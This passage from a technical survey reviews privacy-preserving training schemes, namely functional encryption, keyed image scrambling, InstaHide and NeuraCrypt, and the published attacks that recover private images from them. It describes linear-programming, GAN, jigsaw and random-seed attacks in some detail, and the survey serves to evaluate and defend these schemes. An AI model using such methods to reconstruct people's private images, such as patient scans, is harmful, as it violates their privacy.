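$$x_1=3+t,\qquad x_2=4-2t,\qquad x_3=6+t .$$

Brightness must stay between 0 and 10, which restricts $t$ to values from −3 to 2. The middle pixel can still take any value from 0 to 10. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. If the attacker also requires the middle pixel to lie within 1 of the average of its two neighbours, $t$ must lie between −0.5 and about 0.17. The middle pixel is then between 3.7 and 5, and the outer two are within half a unit of their true values, so any image in this range is a close copy of the original.

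The extra smoothness condition is a guess about what the image looks like, and it can be wrong. An image of a bright dot with the values 0, 10 and 3 produces the same two sums, 13 and 29. If that had been the real image, the condition would have excluded it and the attacker would have recovered the wrong one.

For images with a thousand pixels, Ioniță and Ioniță used linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. Because the attack has nothing to maximise, they set the expression to zero so that the software would return any image that satisfied the constraints. An interior-point solver gave the best results, possibly because such solvers tend to settle in the middle of the permitted range instead of at its edge.

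They arrived at this method after two failures. At first they started from a guessed image and adjusted it step by step until it reproduced the observed values, but they could not keep the pixels within the valid range. They then tried linear programming with the requirement that selected pixels equal the average of their four neighbours exactly, which did not improve the images. It helped to relax the requirement to

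$$|\,p-\bar p\,|\le t,$$

where $p$ is the brightness of a selected pixel, $\bar p$ is the average brightness of its four neighbours, and $t$ is now a tolerance that the attacker chooses.

### Results on photographs

The main test used greyscale photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 1,024 unknowns. With 500 neurons in the first layer and no smoothness constraints, the recovered image of a frog was recognisable but blurred and noisy. It was sharper with 750 and 900 neurons, but accurate only with 1,000, which gave almost as many equations as there were pixels.

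The smoothness limits made up for some of the missing equations. Ioniță and Ioniță applied them to a regular pattern of pixels, which worked better than a random selection, and measured the mean squared error (MSE) of the result:

| Neurons in the first layer | No limits | Limits on 1/16 of pixels | Limits on 1/9 | Limits on 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.0347 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 500 | 0.0265 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
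| 750 | not stated | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The size of these errors implies that brightness is measured from 0 to 1. If so, the typical error per pixel with 500 neurons fell from about 16 percent of the full range to about 10 percent. With 750 neurons, the densest limits made the result slightly worse. The equations already determine most of the image with that many neurons, so additional guesses help less and may do harm at sharp edges.

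For 500 neurons, the authors also mention a best error of 0.0063, well below the 0.011 in the table. The lower figure most likely comes from setting limits on half the pixels instead of a quarter. The authors tried both, and their graph of the error runs up to 512 inequalities, while limits on a quarter of the pixels amount to only 256. For 350 neurons there is no such gap, since the best error they mention is 0.0157.

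Attacking one image took 80 to 400 milliseconds on an average computer. At that speed, the server could attack all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in one to six hours, which would add little to training times like CryptoNN's.

Networks for image recognition usually start with a convolutional layer, which makes the attack easier. This layer slides several small filters across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, so it often produces more sums than the image has pixels. Xu and colleagues demonstrated CryptoNN on LeNet-5, whose first layer has six filters that each produce 28 by 28 sums. That gives 4,704 equations for 1,024 unknown pixels, and Ioniță and Ioniță recovered the encrypted images completely.

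They obtained the same result for ResNet-56, a deeper network, with unaltered colour pictures. A colour picture has 3,072 unknowns, three for each pixel. The first layer of ResNet-56 has 16 channels, each the output of one filter, and three of them were enough for an exact solution by Gaussian elimination. The MSE was around $10^{-29}$, which is rounding error. To test linear programming on the same network, the authors also tried using a single channel. The centre of the picture came out well but the margins did not, so they added about 60 smoothness limits there. (They compare these errors with those of attacks on shared gradients, which start from different information.)

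The exact recoveries are the most serious result because they require no assumptions about the images. The results for small dense layers are harder to judge because the paper gives no error for a guess made without the sums, such as the average CIFAR-10 picture. The MSE values therefore do not show how much of each reconstruction came from the leak. The recognisable frog is better evidence that the leak contributed, since an average over ten kinds of animals and vehicles would not show a frog.

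### Why another encryption scheme would not help

The attack starts after the server has legitimately decrypted $Z$, so it works the same way whether the scheme rests on discrete logarithms, pairings or lattices. FENet's function-hiding version does not stop it, because the server supplies the weights itself. FENet also encrypts every image under a different public key, but this does not help because the attack treats each image separately. The server follows the protocol throughout, so it remains the honest-but-curious attacker that both systems were supposed to withstand.

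A security proof for the cipher gives no protection here because of how FE security is formally defined. Boneh and colleagues' security game allows only pairs of messages that have the same output under the attacker's keys. If the rows of $W$ provide enough independent equations, no two images produce the same $Z$, so no pair of different images qualifies. A scheme can therefore satisfy the definition even when the server can recover every image.

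A narrow first layer may not protect the training images for long. CryptoNN's clients encrypt each image once, but the weights change at each training step, which can give the server new equations about the same pixels. Ioniță and Ioniță describe this possibility but don't test it. Clients could shuffle and re-encrypt their images between passes, so the server would first have to work out which equations belong to the same image. Re-encrypting without shuffling would not be enough, because the equations remain valid whatever key the server used to obtain them.

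The exposure continues after training. When a patient later submits an encrypted scan for diagnosis, the scan is another input $X$, and the server again decrypts $WX$ with weights it knows. For a network like LeNet-5, each query is as vulnerable to recovery as the training images were.

The smoothness limits suit only data in which neighbouring values resemble each other. Ioniță and Ioniță expect similar limits to work for sound, sensor readings and maps of elevation or pollution. They would not work for text or categories. If a record lists marital status next to occupation, the code for one gives no information about the code for the other, and averaging them is meaningless. Such data can still be recovered with enough independent equations, because the solution is then exact whatever the numbers stand for. Even a few equations can be enough if the possible values are limited, as in Ligier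 and colleagues' list of sixteen zeros and ones.

### Keeping the weights from the server

Both remedies that Ioniță and Ioniță propose let the server see $Z$ but hide $W$. In the first, MITIG1, the client chooses the first-layer weights. It encrypts the images with a function-hiding scheme and sends the server restricted keys that conceal the weights. The server decrypts $Z$, runs the rest of the network and returns a list of corrections, $dZ$, which indicates how the error would change with each sum. The client combines these corrections with its images to update the weights, then issues new keys.

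This removes much of the benefit of outsourcing. The client must take part in every training step, and function-hiding encryption relies on pairings, which are very slow. The authors did not build MITIG1. They see its value in the longer term, if cryptographers develop a scheme that lets the server update a concealed key without learning the weights inside it.

MITIG2 drops encryption. Since the client already holds the weights and the images, it multiplies them itself and sends the server only $Z$. The rest proceeds as in MITIG1. This closely resembles split learning, in which a client and a server each train part of a network. To reduce traffic, the server can return its corrections once per batch of images.

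The paper reports a test of MITIG2 on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 300 neurons. It concludes that its remedies are better than the earlier FE systems in security, training time and accuracy. This is easy to believe for MITIG2, because the client multiplies ordinary numbers and doesn't need to round the weights, whereas CryptoNN rounds them to about two decimal places. The size of the advantage is less certain, since CryptoNN's 57 hours of training and 95.49 percent accuracy come from a different network, LeNet-5. No measurements support the claim for MITIG1, and its slow pairings make a gain in training time unlikely.

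The argument for security compares how many values the server sees with how many the client keeps secret. For one image, the server sees $m$ numbers, while the client hides $n$ pixels and $nm$ weights. With 784 pixels and 300 neurons, that is 300 known values and 235,984 unknown ones. For a batch of $b$ images under the same weights, the server sees $bm$ numbers and the client hides $bn+nm$. The server learns less than in CryptoNN or FENet, and the attack in its original form no longer works.

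But having more unknowns than sums does not prove that the inputs are safe. Carpov and colleagues' inversion networks recovered information about 784 unknown pixels from only ten sums, although training those networks required knowing the weights. A server under MITIG2 would need another source of information, such as a few training images it already knows. A formal proof would have to specify what $Z$ may reveal and show that the server learns nothing more. Some leakage is certain, because identical scans produce identical sums under the same weights.

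If the first layer has more neurons than the image has pixels, the number of equations, $bm$, eventually exceeds the number of unknowns, $bn+nm$, as the number of images grows. With 784 pixels and 1,000 neurons, this happens at about 3,630 images. Even then the equations have no unique solution, since for any invertible matrix $A$, the weights $WA^{-1}$ and the images $AX$ produce the same $Z$ as the true ones. Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations is therefore a poor measure of security, whichever is larger. The formal proof for the protocol of Hong and colleagues covers only inference with a trained network.

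To let the server classify new encrypted inputs after training, Ioniță and Ioniță suggest giving it a restricted key for the first-layer weights, which the client still holds. They recommend function-hiding encryption in one place and ordinary functional encryption in another. The ordinary kind would undo the protection, because the server needs the weights themselves to decrypt. The function-hiding scheme avoids this, but Panzade and colleagues explain that it uses a single master key both to encrypt data and to derive restricted keys. Everyone who submits a scan would need that key, which might be acceptable within one hospital but hardly among several clinics that want to keep their patients' data from one another.

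## Scrambled images and the networks trained to restore them

Functional encryption relies on hard mathematical problems to hide pixels, which makes training slow. Learnable image encryption requires much less computation. It is a form of instance encoding, like InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, in which a secret key determines how a program shuffles, inverts or linearly mixes an image's pixels. The output is still an image, so an ordinary network can learn from it, but people see only coloured noise. After training, a clinic could send new scans for diagnosis in the same scrambled form.

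Designers of image-scrambling schemes promise less security than cryptographers do. *Attacks on Image Encryption Schemes for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks* (Chang and Case, 2020) quotes Tanaka, who proposed the first of these schemes in 2018, as admitting that "scrambled images are not exactly encrypted although the perceptual information can be hidden". The schemes aim to prevent both people and the server from telling what the picture shows.

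### Four ways to scramble a picture

Tanaka's scheme cuts the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and splits every colour value into its upper and lower four bits, which gives 96 numbers per block. It then inverts some of these numbers and shuffles them all, in the same way for every block. An additional network in front of the classifier makes up for some of the damage, but accuracy still drops. Ito, Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Image Transformation Network for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks and Its Security Evaluation*, measured 85.18 percent on CIFAR-10, against 91.23 percent without protection.

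Pixel-wise encryption leaves every pixel in its place. It uses a random bit for each of the pixel's three colour values $v$ to determine whether to replace it with $255-v$, as in a photographic negative. Depending on the key, it may also swap the pixel's red, green and blue values. Each image can have its own key, so clients don't need to agree on one. Accuracy in the same comparison was 90.99 percent.

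Encryption-then-compression (EtC) comes from photo sharing, where a website compresses pictures it should not be able to see. EtC cuts the image into blocks of 8 or 16 pixels a side, rearranges the blocks, and rotates, mirrors, inverts or recolours each one. Pixels within a block keep their neighbours, so JPEG compression still works. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, point out that encrypting images with the same key preserves the distance between any two of them. Older learning methods that rely on distances therefore lose no accuracy, which the team confirmed on 2,432 photographs of 38 faces. Preserving distances also lets the server measure how similar two encrypted pictures are. A later extension of Tanaka's scheme also rearranges the blocks and can use a different key for each block.

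Network-based transformation replaces the key with a trained network. Ito and colleagues train a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to minimise

$$L_{\text{class}}-\alpha\,L_{\text{feat}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error on the protected picture, and $L_{\text{feat}}$ measures how much that picture differs from the original in the features an image-recognition network extracts. With $\alpha=0.005$, the protected pictures look almost alike to people, yet the classifier's accuracy is 91.72 percent. It falls to 39.92 percent with $\alpha=0.1$. The formula resembles the adversarial training of Ryffel and colleagues but uses no simulated attacker. This method can't protect training images, because it needs a classifier already trained on readable ones. A second version, built with a generative adversarial network (GAN), can protect them too.

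### Guessing one pixel at a time

Designers first defended these schemes by citing the number of possible keys. In pixel-wise encryption, there are 8 ways to choose which of a pixel's three color values to invert and 6 ways to order them, which makes 48 possibilities per pixel and $48^{n}$ for an image of $n$ pixels. That is too many to try, but an attacker who can guess each pixel separately doesn't need to search every combination.

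Chang and Case found a simple way to make scrambled images recognisable without the key, which later papers call the feature reconstruction attack. The attacker needs only one encrypted image and a description of the method. Suppose three neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky have blue values of 200, 203 and 201, and the key inverts the second, giving 200, 52 and 201. The attacker inverts every value of 128 or more and obtains 55, 52 and 54. The sky is now dark, but it is smooth again, and the same operation elsewhere brings back the outlines of objects. The attack works because neighbouring values in photographs usually lie on the same side of the midpoint. It would fail on a pure black-and-white drawing, because inverting the white pixels would turn the whole image black.

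Chang and Case's second attack tries all 48 possibilities for each pixel and keeps the one closest to a neighbouring pixel that the attacker has already decrypted. For an image of 96 by 96 pixels, that takes about 442,000 comparisons instead of $48^{9216}$ trials. They call both attacks partial because the colours may be wrong and some detail is lost.

Chang and Case recovered images completely when all images shared one key and the attacker could get its own pictures encrypted. The attacker submits pictures with distinctive values and observes where each value ends up. The attack needs at most 16 block-sized pictures against Tanaka's scheme and one picture against pixel-wise encryption. They had no attack on Tanaka's scheme that worked from encrypted images alone. Kiya and colleagues reply that an outsider cannot request encryptions, because only the key holder can make them. That is a reasonable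 answer when one clinic keeps the key to itself, but not when many clients share the key and one of them cooperates with the server.

### Learning to unscramble

The inverse transformation network works like the inversion networks of Carpov and colleagues, but it learns from pairs of plain and encrypted images. In *On the Security of Pixel-Based Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Neural Networks*, Sirichotedumrong, Kinoshita and Kiya (2019) tried this attack on their own pixel-wise scheme. Their network has separate weights for every pixel position, so it can learn what the key does at each one. If every image has a different key, the network has no consistent pattern to learn.

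An attacker may have trouble getting the pairs of original and encrypted images needed to train a restoration network. Anyone can produce them for the U-Net of Ito and colleagues because that network is public. For a scheme with one secret key, the attacker needs images encrypted under that key, which requires access to the encryption program or a leak.

The GAN-based attack removes this obstacle. *SIA-GAN* (Madono, Tanaka and colleagues, 2021) trains one network to turn encrypted images into readable ones and a second to distinguish the results from real photographs. The attacker needs a collection of encrypted images and a collection of ordinary ones, but the two don't have to show the same things. The operator of a server that stores a clinic's scrambled archive already has the first collection and could assemble the second from public sources.

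### The comparison on STL-10

Sirichotedumrong and Kiya (2020), in *Visual Security Evaluation of Learnable Image Encryption Methods against Ciphertext-only Attacks*, ran the three attacks on the same pictures. They used STL-10, a set of 96-by-96-pixel colour photographs, with 5,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. For the GAN-based attack, they encrypted half of the training set and left the other half unencrypted. The numbers below are the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the restored and original pictures, followed by the authors' verdict on the scheme.

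| Scheme | Feature reconstruction | Inverse network | GAN-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka | 0.11, resisted | 0.91, broken | 0.72, broken |
| Pixel-wise, one key | 0.46, broken | 0.17, broken | 0.27, broken |
| Pixel-wise, a key per image | 0.46, broken | 0.04, resisted | 0.15, broken |
| U-Net | 0.03, resisted | 0.31, resisted | 0.08, resisted |
| GAN-based transformation | 0.11, resisted | 0.74, broken | 0.10, resisted |

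Tanaka's scheme did worst against the trained networks. It scrambles every block in the same way with the same key, so one 96-by-96-pixel image contains 576 examples of the same scrambling. Pixel-wise encryption with one key gives only one example per position in each image, which probably explains why the inverse network scored much lower against it. Even without matching pairs of original and scrambled images, the GAN-based attack restored Tanaka's images to an SSIM of 0.72.

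The attack that needs no training did best against pixel-wise encryption. In 2019, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues concluded that their scheme was robust against an attacker with only encrypted images, provided each image had its own key. Chang and Case published the training-free attack a few months later, and in the comparison it scored 0.4646 with one key and 0.4628 with separate keys. Separate keys defeated the inverse network but barely affected this attack, because it uses only one image at a time.

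The verdicts don't follow the scores closely. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya count an SSIM of 0.15 as broken in one row and 0.31 as resisted in another because they also judged the pictures by eye, and SSIM is an imperfect measure of what people recognise. They are also inconsistent about Tanaka's scheme under feature reconstruction, rating it as robust in the summary but reporting in the text that the attack recovered visual information. They give no score for an attacker who ignores the encrypted image and submits an average photograph, so it is unclear how much of the 0.31 comes from the protected picture.

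The U-Net was the only scheme that resisted every attack tested. Ito and colleagues had already trained an inverse network against it on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, and found no visual information in any of the 10,000 restored test images. This is stronger evidence than there is for the other schemes, because the attacker had unlimited pairs of original and protected images. But the protected images must still contain enough information for the classifier to label them, and a different attack might extract more than the label.

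Sirichotedumrong and Kiya dismiss the inverse network as unrealistic for the GAN-based transformation because the transformation network's weights are not public. The weights therefore serve as the secret key. Every client that encrypts its own pictures needs a copy, and one leaked copy would let an attacker make as many pairs of original and transformed pictures as it wanted.

### One key for many images

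Designers keep returning to a shared key because a network trained on images shuffled with one key mostly learns to classify images shuffled with that key. Kiya and colleagues report a classifier that correctly labeled 92.58 percent of CIFAR-10 images when their pixels were shuffled with the key used in training. With other keys, accuracy fell to 20.15 percent on average.

In *Beyond Classification*, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026) show how much a network can learn from a fixed key. They cut scrambled animal pictures into 16 to 64 pieces, shuffled them and trained a network to put them back in order. Several scrambling methods left the puzzles easy to solve, even though they had destroyed the pictures' visible structure. When the team tested the same network on images scrambled with a new key, its accuracy fell sharply towards chance, which is 1 in 16 for the smallest puzzle. The network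 had relied on regular patterns that the key left in each position. The team did not try to restore the pictures, but they note that good performance on such a task can be a sign of leakage.

They also tested a scheme that effectively shuffles pixels with a new random order for every block. Puzzle-solving accuracy dropped to near chance once the blocks were at least as large as the puzzle pieces. Separate keys therefore remove information about the order of the pixels within a block. They don't hide which colours the block contains or where it is, so small blocks still reveal a lot.

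The risk of sharing a key grows with the number of images that use it. *Unveiling Hidden Visual Information* (2024) examines how many images can safely share one key in adversarial visual information hiding, a related method that disguises photographs for face recognition and restores them with a secret network. The paper's attack trains a reconstruction network with two additional objectives that prevent overfitting, so it needs fewer images under the same key than a plain reconstruction attack.

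### Restored pictures and invented ones

Rearranging the blocks defeated the earlier learned attacks. In their 2022 overview, Kiya and colleagues rated EtC, the extended Tanaka scheme and the U-Net as robust against all three attacks from the STL-10 comparison. However, EtC also faces a threat from jigsaw puzzle solvers, programs that can try to reassemble the blocks by matching their edges. Chuman and Kiya (2023), in *A jigsaw puzzle solver-based attack on block-wise image encryption*, applied this idea to encryption for neural networks. A successful solver recovers the actual picture. According to Kiya and colleagues, the puzzle is harder to solve when the blocks are small and numerous, contain little colour, or have been distorted by compression.

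In *Generative Model-Based Attack on Learnable Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2023) describe an attack that aims to reveal a person's sex, hair colour or skin colour, or whether the person wears glasses, rather than recover the actual picture. The attacker knows the encryption method and has ordinary photographs of the same kind, but does not have the key. The attacker encrypts these photographs under other keys and trains a generative model on the pairs. MaungMaung and Kiya justify using other keys with measurements from CLIP, a network that represents images as lists of numbers. Images encrypted under different keys often had a CLIP similarity above 0.9, so a model trained on some keys might also work on others.

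One version of the attack uses StyleGAN, a network that generates photorealistic faces. The attacker trains an encoder to translate an encrypted image into the settings that control the generator, and changes the key after each pass through the data so that the encoder doesn't depend on any one key. The other version uses latent diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture, guided at each step by the CLIP representation of the encrypted image. Both versions use 28,000 celebrity portraits for training and 2,000 for testing.

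On EtC images the earlier attacks recovered nothing, while both new versions produced faces that often shared the skin colour, sex, beard or glasses of the original. On pixel-wise encryption only the StyleGAN version did well. The new attack did poorly on Tanaka's original scheme, although a GAN had restored its images well on STL-10. The diffusion version got some features right and made others up. The extended Tanaka scheme withstood both versions, and StyleGAN produced only an average face. MaungMaung and Kiya attribute this to the scheme's blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, which destroy most of the local detail. The strength of a scheme thus depends on the attack. EtC destroys the layout but keeps each block's texture and much of its colour information, which helps a model that needs only a general impression.

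To check how much the faces revealed, MaungMaung and Kiya ran a program that recognises 40 attributes on the restored versions of 19,962 portraits. Its accuracy was 91.71 percent on the original photographs, 80.49 percent on the diffusion images and 76.62 percent on the StyleGAN images. Many of the attributes are lopsided, since few celebrities in the collection are bald or wear hats, so someone who always gave the more common answer could score about as well. MaungMaung and Kiya don't report such a baseline, which makes the averages weak evidence of a leak. The accuracy for evenly split attributes such as sex would be more informative, if compared with guessing.

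They acknowledge that the attack cannot reproduce the original, only "generate a plausible image". A generator trained on portraits supplies eyes, teeth and hair whether or not the encrypted image contains any information about them. Their models trained on portraits failed on other kinds of pictures. When they trained the diffusion version on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it captured the general style of a scene but not the details. A realistic face may therefore have the right hair colour but show a different person. Police who used such a picture to identify a suspect could easily accuse the wrong person.

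*GAN-Invert* reports reconstructing original face images from the output of ten protection methods. Most of these methods alter a photograph only slightly to keep it looking good, so the result retains far more information that an attacker can use than an EtC image does.

### Vision transformers and the attacks still missing

Most recent schemes use the vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of weighted sums, and then adds information about the patch's position. *Privacy-Preserving Image Classification Using Vision Transformer* (Qi, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2022) showed that this structure suits block-wise encryption, because the encryption can use blocks the same size as the patches.

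An object detector from August 2026 shows why this works so well. Sueyoshi, Nishikawa and Kiya (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models*, shuffle the values within each patch and rearrange the network's first weights to match. Take a patch with only four values, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The weighted sum is 300. If the key reorders the patch to 30, 40, 20 and 10 and the weights to 3, 4, 2 and 1, the sum is still 300. In general, for a patch $x$, first-layer weights $E$ and a shuffling matrix $P$,

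$$(xP^{\top})(PE)=xE,$$

since undoing a shuffle is the same as applying its transpose. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the smallest detector scored 50.1 out of 100 with encryption and 51.4 without. Sueyoshi and colleagues attribute the small loss to JPEG compression. Without the matching weights, the score was practically zero.

The model's creator gives every user of this detector the same shuffling matrix, which shuffles every patch of every picture in the same way. This arrangement was a serious weakness in Tanaka's scheme. A single user who passed the matrix to the server would expose everyone's pictures. Sueyoshi and colleagues test detection accuracy and show examples of encrypted images, but they do not try any attacks.

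Hirose, Imaizumi and Kiya (2025), in *Learnable Image Encryption Without Key Management for Privacy-Preserving Vision Transformer*, try to avoid this dependence on trust by training the classifier on images encrypted with many different keys, so each client can shuffle pixels with a fresh key for every picture. Some key management remains despite the title, because all clients and the model's creator still share the key that rearranges the blocks. The team allows for clients that leak keys or collude with outsiders. Such a client could reveal the order of the blocks, though the pixel keys of other pictures would remain secret. The paper reports resistance to attacks that use only encrypted images, including brute force and jigsaw solvers. Jigsaw solvers are a relevant test, since rearranged blocks are half of the protection, but resisting brute force is a very low standard, as the attacks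 on pixel-wise encryption showed.

*Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation without Key Management* (2026), by the same team, removes the shared key from a scheme for labelling street scenes. The blocks now stay in place, and the program shuffles pixels only within sub-blocks of 16, 8 or 4 pixels a side, with independent keys for each. Accuracy depends heavily on sub-block size. The score below is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions for each kind of object, on a scale from 0 to 100.

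| Sub-block size | Overlap score |
|---|---|
| No encryption | 61.63 |
| 4 pixels | 56.13 |
| 8 pixels | 50.00 |
| 16 pixels | 44.51 |

The most accurate setting also hides the least. Shuffling doesn't change the average brightness of a sub-block, so a 768 by 768 pixel picture still contains a correct mosaic of 192 by 192 squares. Hirose and colleagues say that even this setting conceals number plates, and that independent keys make restoration harder. The second claim agrees with the puzzle experiments of Ranke and colleagues, but Hirose and colleagues test neither claim with an attack. A restoration network or a generative model would be the obvious attack to try, because sub-blocks of 4 by 4 pixels keep much of the local detail that the extended Tanaka scheme destroyed.

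*AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing* (2025), which proposes a scheme for medical images, includes two attacks that Chang and Case designed for encrypted images with no known originals. Both exploit pixels that stay in their original positions and neither learns from examples, so they provide little evidence of how the scheme would fare against a trained network. Ranke and colleagues also warn that similarity scores between plain and encrypted pictures, which designers often publish as evidence of security, do not show that a scheme resists reconstruction or attribute inference.

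## InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, two ways of training on encoded data

InstaHide and NeuraCrypt were meant to do something harder than keyed image scrambling: produce encodings that a hospital could give to strangers for training and that would still resist an attacker with its own trained networks. The team behind each scheme published a challenge for others to break. Two overlapping groups around the security researcher Nicholas Carlini solved these challenges in 2020 and 2021, although the NeuraCrypt challenge they solved required less than recovering images.

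### Mixing pictures and flipping signs

*InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposed a light form of encryption for hospitals that train a network together. Each hospital first shifts every image's pixel values so that they average zero. To encode a scan, it takes a weighted average of that scan, another private scan chosen at random, and two to four pictures from a large public collection. It then flips the sign of each pixel with probability one half. The hospital encodes each scan again for every pass through the data, choosing the other images, weights and sign flips anew each time.

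Take a single pixel whose values are 0.6 and −0.2 in the two private scans and 0.1 and −0.5 in two public pictures. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the blend is

$$0.24-0.06+0.02-0.05=0.15,$$

and the hospital releases either 0.15 or −0.15. The label gets the same weights. If the first scan is healthy and the second diseased, the label reads 0.4 healthy and 0.3 diseased.

Blending images is a known way to improve training, so the encoding reduces accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a network reached 94.8 percent accuracy without protection, 90.7 percent when trained on blends of four images, and 89.8 percent with blends of six. Training took less than 5 percent longer. Huang and colleagues compare these accuracies with 72.0 percent for differentially private training, which adds noise to limit what any single example can reveal.

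Huang and colleagues knew that blending alone hides little. An attacker can multiply a public picture by the blend, pixel by pixel, and add up the products. The total is near zero for an unrelated picture and clearly larger for one in the blend, so the attacker can test public pictures one at a time and subtract the matches. The sign flips were supposed to prevent this. Huang and colleagues estimated that without this test, an attacker would have to try about $10^{7(k-2)}$ combinations of public pictures, where $k$ is the number of images in the blend, or guess which of $2^d$ patterns of flips was used for an image of $d$ pixels.

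The InstaHide paper also conjectured that nobody could tell which encodings came from the same image. As evidence, it reported that a few summary statistics and single pixel values had indistinguishable distributions across encodings of ten different images. A network trained to undo the sign flips still got about a quarter of the signs wrong. The public InstaHide challenge consisted of 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, with six images blended in each encoding.

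### From 5,000 encodings back to 100 images

Carlini and colleagues begin by taking the absolute value of every pixel, which removes the flips. Both 0.15 and −0.15 become 0.15. The attacker still doesn't know whether the original blend was positive or negative at that pixel, but the number of possible flip patterns no longer matters. Huang and colleagues had noted in their paper that random flips amount to keeping only absolute values.

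The next task is to find encodings that share a private image. The attackers made their own encodings from public datasets and trained a network to tell whether two encodings share one. It was right for 91 percent of the pairs in a validation set, which isn't accurate enough to group the challenge encodings directly. Each challenge encoding shares a private image with about 200 others. If the network errs equally often on matching and non-matching pairs, it also reports more than 400 false matches per encoding.

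Grouping removes most of these errors. Starting from one encoding, a program repeatedly adds the encoding that is most similar to all the members so far, so a chance resemblance to one member has little effect. It repeats this from every encoding and merges the overlapping results into 100 groups, one for each private image. Another network compares an encoding with four members of a group at once, which raises the accuracy to 96 percent. InstaHide puts exactly two private images in each encoding and uses each private image equally often, 100 times in the challenge, so an assignment algorithm then finds the most plausible solution that meets both constraints.

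The attacker can read the blending weights from the labels. A label of 0.4 healthy and 0.3 diseased gives both weights. If both scans have the same diagnosis, the label shows only the sum of the weights, and the attacker assumes they are equal.

What remains is a system of equations like the one that Ioniță and Ioniță solved for CryptoNN, but with noise. At each pixel position, the challenge gives 5,000 equations for 100 unknown values:

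$$\min_{z}\;\big\|\,|Uz|-|y|\,\big\|_2 .$$

Here $y$ lists the pixel's values in all the encodings, $z$ lists its unknown values in the private images, and $U$ contains the weights. The public images add an unknown amount to each equation, which the attack treats as random noise. The attack adjusts $z$ step by step until the remaining noise is as small as possible. A network with 73 parameters then corrects the colours.

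Carlini and colleagues recovered nearly identical versions of all 100 challenge images in under an hour. In separate tests on 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack took about two hours on a graphics processor and two on an ordinary processor. The researchers report no average error but print every recovered image. The challenge is the stronger test because the recognition network had trained on other images from the two CIFAR collections, whereas nobody outside the InstaHide team knew where the challenge images came from. The attackers also changed no settings for the challenge.

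### A predictable random-number generator

At first the attackers could not compare their challenge results with the originals, which Huang and colleagues had kept secret. They later obtained a close substitute by exploiting an unrelated programming mistake. The InstaHide software drew its random choices from the Mersenne Twister, a generator suitable for simulations but not for keeping secrets. A starting number with only $2^{32}$ possible values determined the generator's entire output. Each value took about 0.1 milliseconds to test, so testing them all took 120 processor hours, or a little over an hour on 100 cores.

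From the random number generator's seed, an attacker could work out which images each blend contained, their weights and every sign flip. Knowing the signs made the equations linear, and the recovered images were cleaner. An attacker who also has the public images can remove the noise and recover every pixel exactly. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 but could not do it for the challenge, whose public images were never released. They stress that a better generator would fix this flaw but would not stop their main attack. Releasing only absolute values would also have been safer, because the signs could not then have been recovered.

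### What the InstaHide team answered

Huang and colleagues acknowledged the recovered images in a revised version of their paper and gave three reasons the attack might fail in practice: its running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, it does not work on an individual encoding, and in the most typical use an attacker would not see the encodings.

The point about computing time has some merit. If an attack on 100 images takes an hour and the time grows with the cube of the number of images, an attack on 10,000 would take a million hours. But an attacker can divide the work among many machines, and Carlini and colleagues had not tried to make their program fast. A hospital's scans also need protection for decades, during which attacks are likely to improve.

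*InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images*, a separate paper by Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), shows that if the images are pure random noise, about $n\log n$ encodings contain enough information to recover all $n$ private images exactly. The recovery algorithm takes exponential time because it must guess the missing signs, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid exponential time in this last step. The practical attack avoids this step by recovering only a close approximation of each image, which is still enough to violate a patient's privacy.

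An attacker who has the public pictures can attack a single encoding. Carlini and colleagues blended one private image with three public ones, trained a network to restore the signs, and searched a pool of 9,900 public pictures for the best matches. They found all three in 69 percent of cases and at least two in 85 percent. Subtracting the right pictures left a near-perfect copy of the private one. However, Huang and colleagues recommend blending with random crops from a much larger collection. In their test with crops, a similar search placed a correct picture among its top 100 candidates only about 5 percent of the time. Carlini and colleagues did not test crops, so this part of the dispute is unresolved.

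Carlini and colleagues report that their main attack works better when InstaHide blends in more public pictures, because the sum of many pictures behaves more like the random noise that the attack assumes.

Huang and colleagues see federated learning as the typical use of InstaHide. Each hospital trains on its own computers and shares only the resulting corrections to the network. An attacker would first have to work out the encodings from these corrections, and the published attack does not include that step. But Huang and colleagues also recommended InstaHide to hospitals that have little computing power and want to send their encodings to a server. They argued that InstaHide was secure in federated learning because even an attacker with all the encodings would learn nothing useful. Without that premise, any safety has to come from federated learning itself.

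### A secret network for X-rays

Yala, Esfahanizadeh and colleagues (2021) designed *NeuraCrypt* to let hospitals openly publish encoded X-rays with readable diagnoses, so that anyone could train a model on them. The hospital's secret key is a neural network with random weights, about 22.9 million of them in the tested version. The encoder cuts a 256-by-256-pixel image into 256 square patches and passes each through the secret network. Each layer computes weighted sums, and a step called ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Before the last layer, the encoder adds random numbers that mark the patch's position and are the same for every image. It then shuffles the 256 outputs into a new order for each image.

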